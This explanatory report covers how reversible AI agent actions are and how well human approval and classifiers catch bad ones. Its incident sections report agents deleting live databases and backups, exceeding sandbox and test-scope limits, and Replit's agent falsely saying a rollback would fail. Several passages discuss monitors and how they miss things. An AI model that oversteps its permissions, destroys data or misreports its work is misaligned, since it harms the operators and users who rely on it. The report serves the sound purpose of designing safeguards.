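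The decline in review doesn't seem to come from people neglecting AI-written code in particular. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI and found that people typically reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often, by about 8 percentage points. But the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive contributors accounted for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in the open-source projects it studied, most pull requests made jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review.

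Results from He and colleagues weaken the case for having a person read every change. The researchers recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go ahead without human review and keep track of the code that people no longer read. For instance, a company could let automated checks approve a new button colour and have its reviewers read changes to the payment code.

On-call engineers have less reason to be reassured, because their work depends on the number of bad changes rather than the share. Although the share of changes that were reversed stayed flat, He and colleagues estimate that the number of reversals per developer rose about 1.4-fold because developers were making more changes. Each bad change that reaches production can cause another incident, in which the engineer may have only minutes to check the repair.

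## Reversibility and limits on damage

An engineer who has only a few minutes to check a repair can still ask how much harm it would do if it were wrong. That depends on the action's reversibility and its blast radius. Reversibility is how fully and quickly people can undo the action's effects, and how much effort or money that takes. The blast radius is everything that a wrong action could damage.

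How easily an action can be undone doesn't determine how widely it does damage. If an agent deletes the only copy of an engineer's notes, nobody can recover them, but nothing else is lost. If it turns off card payments, no customer can check out, but an engineer can turn payments back on in seconds.

The damage a command can do depends on what it can reach, which may be far more than anyone intended. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports one example. A junction is a link that makes a folder appear in a second place, so a command to clear one folder can also clear another that the engineer didn't mean to touch.

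*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a system exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever made the change must be able to write that state back without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. If an action does not meet all three, a further step such as a refund may still lead to an acceptable result at a known cost. The paper calls such actions compensable and classes anything worse as hard to recover or irreversible.

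Time matters too, because damage builds up until somebody notices the mistake:

loss = (minutes until someone notices + minutes to undo) × loss per minute + damage that undoing can't repair

Suppose an agent changes a setting and all of a shop's payments stop. An alert goes off, an engineer notices within five minutes and restores the setting in another five, and the shop loses $5,000. If the change instead makes one payment in fifty fail, the shop loses only $10 a minute, but nobody may notice for three days. By then the loss is $43,200, even though the engineer can restore the setting just as easily.

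### Restarts, emails and backups

Few actions in operations are completely reversible or completely irreversible.

| Action | What an engineer can restore | What may stay lost | When people notice a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting a service | The running program | Requests in progress, and evidence held in memory | Usually within minutes |
| Changing a database's structure | The old structure | Data from deleted columns | At once, or when a monthly report fails |
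| Sending an email | Nothing, though the shop can send a correction | The secrecy of whatever it contained | When a recipient replies |
| Replacing credentials | Access, by issuing new ones | Work that failed in the meantime | When a program next logs in, perhaps weeks later |
| Deleting a backup | A backup of today's data | Older versions of the data | Often only when they need the backup |

Even a restart, which seems the safest of these and which Kubernetes performs all the time without human approval, can cause damage. If the payment service restarts at the wrong moment, it may leave a customer's card charged with no record of the order. Waghmare and Sufi treat any change to a system's availability as hard to recover from. That seems too strict for restarting one of ten identical servers, but about right for stopping the only copy of a database.

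Undoing even a simple change, such as adding an empty table to a database, can destroy data. Waghmare and Sufi tried this on a small test database. If somebody had added a row to the new table in the meantime, removing the table erased the row too. A check that compared the database with its state before the agent acted would have reported a perfect recovery, because the two were identical.

Credential changes are awkward to reverse for a different reason. If the shop replaced a password because a criminal had obtained it, restoring the old one would be worse than keeping the new one.

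Deleting a backup does no immediate harm. The checkout still works and no alert goes off, but later mistakes become harder to repair.

People also disagree about which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi's draft list covers 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, 115 are rated irreversible in their broadest use. When Sufi rated a sample of the tools again with an AI's help, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the list, and nearly all the others were more pessimistic. Much of the disagreement came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it, which can't be determined from a tool's name.

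### Making a dangerous action tolerable

Engineers can often reduce the harm from a wrong action without improving the agent. Suppose the shop's agent proposes to delete a million abandoned shopping baskets that are slowing down the checkout. If the condition it uses to select them is slightly wrong, it will delete paid orders as well.

The engineers can start with a preview, in which the software counts the records that match the condition and shows a sample without deleting anything. If the count is three million instead of one million, something is wrong. But a preview covers only the effects its designers thought to include. Another program might respond to each deletion by cancelling a delivery, and customers may change their baskets between the preview and the real command.

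Next, the agent can run the deletion on a copy of the database in an isolated test environment, then make some test purchases. This shows what the command does as well as which records it matches. However, the copy may lack the unusual old orders that cause trouble, and the isolation protects the shop only if the agent can't reach the live database from the test environment.

*Parallax* (2026) proposes automatically saving a snapshot, a copy of the current data, before an agent deletes files, changes settings or writes to a database. It recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside the local system, such as sending an email, because restoring a snapshot can't undo them.

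Restoring a snapshot can also destroy good work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later change to a different paragraph, and then restored the snapshot, which erased the later change every time. Comparing the versions and removing only the agent's edit preserved it. When both edits were on the same line, this second method stopped and left the file unchanged. If the shop discovers after two hours that it has deleted paid orders, it should copy the missing orders back from the snapshot, because restoring the whole database would erase two hours of new orders.

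The agent can then delete the baskets of 1% of customers and wait before continuing. Releasing a change to a small share of users first limits the damage from an obvious fault, but a short trial can miss a rare one. If the deletion spoils one order in 1,000 and the trial covers 100 orders, the chance that the trial includes a spoiled order is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. Some changes can't be tried on a few customers first, because all the customers share one database structure.

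Finally, the engineers can give the agent a credential that only lets it delete baskets and that expires after an hour. A deletion with a wrong condition then can't affect the orders table. The agent could still delete the wrong baskets, and the restriction fails if the agent finds a more powerful credential in a file it can read.

Some systems build recovery into the agent's work. *POLAR* (2026) describes one called STRATUS, which divides a repair into limited transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. It also keeps a list of the actions it has taken, which a separate undo agent can reverse depending on a measure of the fault's severity. An agent's actions can only be reversed this way if it recorded them at the time. Such systems seem to be uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found that rollback was the rarest capability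 and that undoing effects on the outside world was rarer still.

These techniques can be worth more than a person's approval. In the earlier example of a rollback that could mishandle recent orders, an agent that is wrong 5% of the time costs the shop an average of $10,000 per rollback if it acts alone, and $7,050 if an engineer who catches 80% of errors has to approve it. Now suppose the agent first returns one server in ten to the old version for five minutes, at a cost of $2,500 in lost sales, and automatic checks on that server also catch 80% of errors. A mistake caught at this stage costs about $20,000 instead of $200,000. The average total is

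$2,500 + 0.05 × (0.8 × $20,000 + 0.2 × $200,000) = $5,300

The trial is better than approval here mainly because it takes half as long. It would lose that advantage if the damage to orders took an hour to appear.

### Agents that damaged live systems

Engineers who are wary of agents often mention the Replit case. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was using the coding agent from Replit, which lets people build software by describing it. He had declared a code freeze and, according to Vanlightly's essay on what happens after AI makes mistakes, had told the agent not to touch anything. But the agent could still change the live database, and deleted it.

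According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. The rollback did work. "It turns out Replit was wrong," Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. An agent's claim that its action cannot be undone therefore needs checking. But a rollback affects the user's whole development environment, including edits made by hand, according to documentation quoted by The Stack.

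Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the deletion "should never be possible" and announced automatic separation of development databases from live ones. That separation would have prevented the loss. The freeze was an instruction that nothing in the software enforced.

An incident in April 2026 did more harm. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, describes how Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the hosting company. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the error began in a test environment, but the agent could use an access token that also worked on the live system. Railway's software deleted the data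 without requiring confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume.

The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, and PocketOS began to rebuild its records by hand. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the data, apparently all of it. A token restricted to the test environment would have prevented the deletion, and backups stored elsewhere would have let PocketOS recover without waiting for Railway. Crane had an interest in blaming the suppliers, but Railway has since broadened its policy of keeping deleted data for 48 hours, which supports the complaint that its software made deletion too easy.

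In July 2026 another agent, running Claude Opus 5, destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that backups restored only part of the data, and attributes the damage to the agent's unlimited permissions. A credential that worked only on the test database would have prevented the agent from destroying the live one.

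The damage agents can do extends beyond databases. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, erasing months of work. If the report is accurate, read-only access to the finished episodes would have prevented the loss.

In all four cases, an agent had permission to destroy something it had no need to destroy. These cases can't show how often this happens. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents did harm without an attacker's involvement, but nobody knows how many agents did similar work safely. Companies may hide their accidents, and journalists rarely report on agents that cause no damage. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data security products. The collection is more useful as a list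 of failures to guard against than as an estimate of how often they happen.

### How often agents go beyond their task

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Tests can measure how often agents reach outside one because the number of trials is known, though the conditions are artificial. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic gives its models routine tasks in sandboxes that it has deliberately weakened, with something outside that would help complete the task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases.

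An agent reaching outside its sandbox is less serious than it using what is there. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests of November 2026, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This is a large improvement between two models released in the same year, and it makes older incidents a poor guide to how often current models overstep.

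The scenarios were designed to be tempting, so neither figure measures the rate in ordinary work. Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and it may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also warn that more capable models are better at finding ways out and can take more serious actions once outside. The average harm could therefore stay the same or grow even as escapes become rarer.

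Anthropic tried three simple measures: describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, checking actions before they ran, and giving the model a way to report weaknesses. These reduced how often the model reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. Instructions shouldn't be the only protection, as the case of Replit's agent shows, but these results suggest that clear instructions are still worth giving.

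Agents have also exceeded their task outside a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a security exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The testers had turned on internet access and turned off the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards, so that rate is a poor guide to how an agent that repairs checkouts would behave. The incident does show that an agent can affect people outside its task when a limit is missing. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

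### Does a reversible action need approval?

Many engineers would accept that an agent needs no approval for an action they can undo. Approval adds a cost to every action, while undoing adds one only when the agent is wrong. Skipping approval often makes financial sense. If a wrong action can cost at most $5,000, a review that costs $5,050 during an outage isn't worth having even for an agent that is always wrong. On a quiet afternoon, when the same review costs $50 and catches 80% of errors, it saves money only if the agent is wrong more than 1.25% of the time.

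The rule also lets people focus on a few decisions. Irreversible actions made up less than 1% of tool calls in Anthropic's customer data, so an agent that asked only about those would rarely interrupt anyone.

But the $5,000 figure assumes that an engineer notices the fault within five minutes. For the payment fault that went unnoticed for three days, a $50 review saves money if the agent is wrong more than about once in 700 actions. Some mistakes stay hidden much longer. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security exercises. The first break-in was in April, and two of the organisations had not noticed until Anthropic contacted them.

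A reversible action can become irreversible if nobody notices the mistake in time. A company that keeps deleted data for 48 hours can easily recover from a mistaken deletion on a Tuesday morning. But if an agent deletes the data at six on a Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday, the company can no longer recover it. Before letting an agent act alone, engineers should therefore compare how long they can undo the action with how long a mistake might go unnoticed.

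A series of reversible steps can also have an irreversible result. Reading a customer's address changes nothing, and opening a web page usually changes nothing either. But if an agent reads the address and then opens a link that contains it, the agent has disclosed the address to whoever runs the site. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own memory, which software can always restore to an earlier point, from the outside world, which it can restore only in part. Deleting the address from the agent's memory wouldn't undo the disclosure.

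Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule designed for such sequences. After an agent has read data, the rule requires approval for any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and examined 29 runs in which an attacker's instructions had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. The rule would have held that action for approval in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that distinguished only between reading and writing. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. All of the advantage came from treating web visits as possible leaks, so the result is good evidence for monitoring web visits but not for the rule in general.

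Long sequences are harder to reverse even when nothing leaves the system, because each extra change may not undo cleanly. The order of changes also matters. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent saved a change to a shared code history and a colleague then saved another. The usual undo command removed the colleague's change, which was the most recent, and left the agent's in place. Adding a check for later changes made the undo stop before it did any harm.

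The rule fails if the agent can damage what engineers need to undo its actions. The PocketOS database seemed recoverable, but the request that deleted it also deleted the backups. An agent could also remove the old version that a rollback needs, erase the log of its changes, or replace the password that the engineer would use to repair the damage. Any of these can happen without stopping the checkout, so they may not set off an alert. They should require approval even when the agent is fixing something minor, but it would be better to give the agent no permission to do them.

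The shop's engineers usually undo a mistake by rolling back the release, but they can't fully undo a wrong rollback. They can reinstall the new version in minutes, but that won't repair the orders the old version mishandled. They have a good case for letting the agent roll back without approval if they make the old version handle such orders correctly, test the switch in both directions and keep both versions where the agent can't delete them, rather than just confirming that a rollback command exists.

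## Whether approving each action works as a check

An engineer who requires approval for each of an agent's actions assumes that the reviewer will notice a bad one. In the approval formula, *h* is the chance that the reviewer catches an error, and it has mostly been set at 80% in the shop's calculations. If the real figure is far lower, approval prompts prevent little damage.

### Why people miss what they check

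Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in industrial plants. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than an operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" when the computer weighs more information than a person can, and does it faster. The operator then can't check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

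Boredom makes checking harder. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. A traditional remedy was to make operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

An approval prompt avoids part of this problem because the agent stops until the engineer answers, so the engineer doesn't have to watch a screen for a rare event. But the engineer still has to notice the rare bad request among many good ones, often while doing something else.

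Having other work to do seems to greatly affect how well people catch an automatic system's failures. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people work in a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions and sometimes missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures, which the researchers attributed to complacency. When people only had to monitor the system, they detected its failures very well, however reliable it was.

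A developer who answers approval prompts while writing other code is much like the people with three tasks. The shop's on-call engineer, who has one broken checkout and one proposed rollback to consider, is closer to those who only had to monitor.

Repetition also dulls attention, an effect psychologists call habituation. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, paid people to dismiss the same dialog box as many times as they could in five minutes. A line in the box counted the dismissals. Halfway through, the line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. Only 14% of people with the ordinary box followed the instruction the first time it appeared, and 61% never did. Highlighting the line in yellow on black raised the first figure only to 15%. When people had to retype the line before they could press "Yes", about 74% noticed the change immediately.

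The researchers wanted extreme habituation, and the line had told people nothing useful until it changed. But habituation developed quickly. Even among people who had seen only 22 of the ordinary boxes before the change, just 13% noticed it at once.

Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. In an online experiment, *The Fog of Warnings* found that people who had got used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a one-time security warning and were less likely to obey it. This happened because they generalised from one message to the other, not because they were tired. So even a rested engineer could miss a request to delete a database if it looks like the last forty requests to search a log.

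### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

The largest test of approval prompts comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a classifier, a separate model that checks actions before they run.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

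| | People | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands stopped | 13.6% (143 of 1,053) | 89% (937 of 1,053) |
| Stopped early in a session | About 17% | No change with session length |
| Stopped after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | No change with session length |

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, though it may partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who click without reading get there sooner. The 17% is more surprising, because it means about five in six people approved the command even early in a session, when tiredness from that session's prompts can't be the main explanation. They may have already had the habit from other work, not understood the command, or not cared what happened to a test environment.

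The classifier stopped 800 commands that people approved. Of the 116 it wrongly allowed, people stopped only six, or about 5%. In this test, having a person approve every command as well would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%, hardly better than the classifier alone.

### What the approval rates show

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. Salerno and colleagues similarly suggest that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

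But a 97% approval rate proves little by itself. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. Real users reject about 30 times as many. Some of those rejections must be for other reasons, such as wanting the agent to try a different approach, and the approval rate can't show whether users rejected the dangerous request.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they don't approve everything by reflex. However, a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does. A developer may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, whereas few people have strong feelings about a command that runs the tests. This rejection rate is good evidence that people engage with plans, but not that they would catch a dangerous step in one.

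According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have either used that setting or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions had gone ahead under automatic approval, which some users accept to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. Even a short, familiar command may run a script whose contents never appear in the prompt.

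### Weighing the experiment

The testers had nothing of their own at stake. A developer whose own files are at risk, or an engineer who will have to explain an outage, might read more carefully. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful.

Higher stakes don't reliably make people read prompts, either. Wu and colleagues, who found that even careful code reviewers often approve actions unread, also looked at 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed. These developers reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. These are self-reports and don't give a catch rate, but they make it harder to dismiss the 13.6% as the result of testers who didn't care.

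Anthropic sells auto mode, the alternative to approving each action, and published these results while announcing that it would become the default on several plans. The company also reports that business customers who adopt auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. No outside group seems to have repeated the test. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a response written the next day, the developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval makes people careless, but points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the commands. Willison also asks for independent confirmation of the company's wider security claims, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

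A block rate also means little without the rate of wrongful blocks, since software that refused every command would stop all the dangerous ones. The August results don't include that rate. Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

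Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 89% of those and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest. In 100,000 actions it would stop 89 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so about four out of five blocks would be mistakes. It would still block far fewer actions than users who reject 3% of requests, since they would turn down 3,000. A wrongful block does little harm in most coding work because the agent usually finds another way. During an outage, though, it could keep the shop's checkout broken for another hour, at a cost of $30,000. A 0.4% chance of that would add about $120 to the average cost of a correct rollback.

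### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic tried to answer the objection about artificial conditions with data from real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data with the company. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

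Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least that severe. In auto mode the figure was 2.4%. The difference also appeared at every other severity level the company tested.

These percentages describe only flagged sessions, which may be a very unusual sample. If the software flagged 1,000 of 100,000 sessions with manual approval and 3,000 of 100,000 in auto mode, then 6.3% of the first group would be 63 harmful sessions and 2.4% of the second would be 72, so auto mode would have had slightly more harmful sessions. If it flagged the same number in each mode, manual approval would have had more than twice as many. Without the number of flagged sessions in each mode, nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth.

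People also chose which mode to use, and Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production themselves. If they follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious damage, and would look worse even if the two kinds of check were equally good. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which mode is safer, though it does show that serious harm gets past manual approval in real use.

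### A test in which people did better

People caught far more in the closest thing to an independent test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions.

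Several differences could explain why this is so much higher than 13.6%. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. There were only 18 prompts, so people had little time to start approving them out of habit, and more than a third of the actions were overreaches. The seven overreaches were also milder than a dangerous command, and people may sometimes have approved one because they liked the idea. For example, 88% of the people asked to approve each action agreed to an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight.

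In a second group, a model automatically allowed eight of the 18 requested actions, and people decided the other ten. They blocked 53.9% of the overreaches, so cutting the prompts nearly in half brought no improvement. With only 18 actions, people may not have been tired enough for fewer prompts to help. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that fewer prompts lead to better decisions.

Reviewers also disagree about which actions are risky. When people labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), their agreement was only 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Anthropic avoided this problem by using a clearly dangerous command, so people might do even worse with a subtle one.

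### The shop's calculation with a lower catch rate

With an agent that is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer who caught 80% of errors saved the shop $8,000 on average, at a cost of $5,050. At the testers' catch rate, the saving is

0.05 × 0.136 × $200,000 = $1,360

Approval now loses the shop $3,690 per rollback and would be worthwhile only if the agent were wrong more than 18.6% of the time. At the 5% catch rate testers showed after 50 prompts, approval saves $500.

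This calculation somewhat understates the value of approval, because it combines the catch rate of a quick click with the cost of a ten-minute review. An engineer who spent ten minutes on the logs would presumably catch more than 13.6% of errors, and one who clicked at once would cost the shop much less. At $505 a minute for lost sales and the engineer's time, a check that catches 13.6% of errors pays for itself if it delays the rollback by less than about 2.7 minutes. An engineer already at a desk could manage that, but one who has to wake up and find a laptop probably couldn't. On a quiet afternoon, when a review costs $50, the same check is worthwhile if the agent is wrong more than about once in 540 actions.

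Neither catch rate comes from a test on rollbacks. A wrong rollback usually looks like an ordinary command but rests on a mistaken diagnosis, so a reviewer can recognise it only by checking the evidence. A classifier built to detect destructive or unauthorised commands might miss it every time. The engineer might catch far more than 13.6% of wrong rollbacks with good evidence and two minutes to read it, but no more than that with a one-line summary.

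### Fewer and larger decisions

The more approval prompts a developer gets, the less attention each one receives. A developer willing to spend ten minutes supervising a task can give six seconds to each of a hundred prompts, or two minutes to each of five. *Oversight Has a Capacity* also treats the reviewer's attention as limited, and finds that safety is greatest when the system asks about only some of the actions it could. The AI industry is moving towards this view. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, approval of individual actions is already showing strain, and Microsoft has argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer.

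Engineers who approve each action may therefore get less protection than they would from approving a plan. An engineer can see from a plan what the agent intends to do and why, which is easier to judge than a single command out of context. The engineer can also catch a misunderstanding of the task before the agent starts work. Developers in Wu's survey gave such misunderstandings as their most common reason for stepping in.

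Asking for approval only at the end is no better. In the interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), seven of eight people disliked having to confirm an agent's work only when it had finished. They didn't want to check everything either, and one said that if they had to, "I'd rather do it myself". Of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted agents to stop before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to stop when instructions were ambiguous. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) likewise suggests that people often contribute most when there is an important choice to make or something unexpected happens.

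A plan can't cover everything, though. The agent that deleted PocketOS's live database had started with a problem in a test environment, and no sensible plan for that work would have included the deletion. The engineer still needs a separate approval prompt for an irreversible step, if the agent has permission to take it at all. Few tool calls are irreversible, so these prompts would be rare.

Rare prompts should also look different from routine ones, so that habits formed on routine prompts don't carry over. The retyping experiment suggests that it would help to make the engineer type the name of a database before deleting it. Such a step would be maddening for every file search, but it is a small burden for a few decisions a session. It may become less effective with practice, since operators who could log numbers without noticing them could presumably learn to type names the same way.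 Showing what a command will do also helps. In Wu's survey, developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands and production changes without close review, though they may just be more careful people.

Larger reviews can also fail. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked work that agents had done. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, though the share of defects they found varied widely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an improved display of an agent's work on 12 people. They found errors faster with it, but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

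The third group in Yan's experiment decided even earlier, by setting general rules before the agent started, and did worst. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They blocked only about 40% of the overreaches, yet felt as much in control as the other groups. Only "never" blocks an action outright, but they chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaches they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group separately, after random assignment had ended, so the comparison isn't perfect.

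Companies rarely know how well their engineers review an agent's proposed actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends judging oversight by what it detects, how much time it takes and how well people recover from mistakes, rather than by whether there is an approval button. An online shop could measure detection with drills, occasionally giving its engineers a recorded incident with a wrong repair attached and counting how many they reject. It would need to include correct repairs too, because otherwise an engineer who rejected everything would get a perfect score, even though doing so in a real incident would leave the checkout broken whenever the agent was right.

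## How deployed tools separate analysis from action

Engineers can decide how carefully to review an agent's proposals, but the vendor decides the available settings and their defaults. Vendors set the boundary between analysis and action differently, and several changed it during 2026.

### Agents for live systems

Azure SRE Agent looks after software that runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Microsoft says the agent can at first read a customer's systems but not change them. The customer can then give it permission to change one resource, a group of resources or everything in a subscription. A separate setting, the run mode, determines whether the agent must ask before it uses that permission.

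Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two modes. In Review mode, the agent investigates, proposes a repair and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the repair and then reports what it did. Microsoft says an earlier version required approval for any action the agent took on a user's behalf.

Microsoft illustrates Review mode with an alert at 3:47 a.m. A service is using 94% of its memory, nobody has released new software recently, and the agent has a record of a restart that helped in January. It proposes another restart. Somebody approves, memory use falls to 42%, and the agent reports the incident as resolved. But the restart doesn't reveal why the memory filled up, so it may well fill up again.

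Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a similar agent, now called Ops Agent. Until August 2026, when it was called DevOps Agent, it could investigate problems and open tickets and support cases, but its tools could not change a customer's resources, according to AWS. On August 25, AWS added "directed actions", operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform, according to AWS's *What's new*. Actions that change anything are off by default. The agent proposes the exact operation, its target and the steps for undoing it, and AWS promises that nothing runs until a person approves. AWS documents no equivalent of Microsoft's Autonomous mode.

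Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the new feature on two broken demonstration systems. In one, a rule that let traffic reach a database had been deleted. The agent's plan included the right command to restore it, but the agent couldn't run the command because it wasn't on AWS's list of supported actions. In the other, a network route was missing. Takayama pressed "Approve", the agent added the route, and the application recovered. A shop that wants this agent to roll back its checkout should therefore test beforehand that it can, because the agent may recommend the right fix without being able to carry it out.

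AWS also limits what an approval allows. The customer gives the agent a role that caps its permissions. AWS's ready-made role is broad and excludes little besides services that manage identities and credentials. But when a person approves an operation, the agent receives temporary credentials that work only for that operation on that resource. If the shop's engineer approves a rollback of the checkout, the agent can't use those credentials to change the customer database.

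AWS and Microsoft leave deletion to people instead of relying on approval to prevent mistakes. AWS's agent refuses to delete resources even if the customer's role permits it and an operator approves, because AWS wants people to do it with their own credentials. Microsoft's agent refuses to run Azure commands that delete or remove something, and sends the user to Azure's website. A person who has to open another program and delete a database by hand is probably less likely to do it out of habit than one who clicks "approve". But Microsoft is more permissive about access. Its examples of commands the agent can run include one that gives someone a new role in a system, if the agent's own permissions allow it.

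Datadog, which sells observability software, lets teams decide separately for different actions whether its Bits agent needs approval. According to Datadog's *Bits Remediation*, the agent can run scripts, send requests to other software and open code fixes as pull requests, within limits the team sets. In one Datadog example, a team lets the agent adjust a checkout service's memory limit in staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system, but requires approval for the same change elsewhere. This comes closest to calibrating trust separately for each kind of action, though the team still has to work out how much trust each kind deserves.

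Grafana's Assistant does less than that. Grafana Labs' *Understand Assistant investigations* explains that each investigation ends in a report with recommended next steps and the queries and evidence behind the findings. The Assistant can turn these into incident updates or to-do items for a team, but an engineer still has to make the repair. Grafana Labs' *Manage Assistant access with RBAC* (role-based access control) adds that the Assistant shows users only data they already had permission to see. In Grafana's own survey, 77% of respondents saw value in autonomous action, so some of its customers may want more than these investigations offer.

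All of these companies except Datadog describe a log of what the agent did. Microsoft records each command, when it ran, what led to it and whether it worked. AWS records which operator approved each action, and keeps a journal of the agent's reasoning that the agent can't alter afterwards. When a repair goes wrong, the approval record shows only who approved it, but the journal can help the team work out whether that person had enough evidence to notice the mistake.

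### Agents for writing code

Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could also have it present a plan for approval, confine it to a sandbox, or turn off the prompts with the "dangerously-skip-permissions" setting. Anthropic later added another option, auto mode, which uses a classifier. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, offers a similar choice between Full Access and Auto-review modes.

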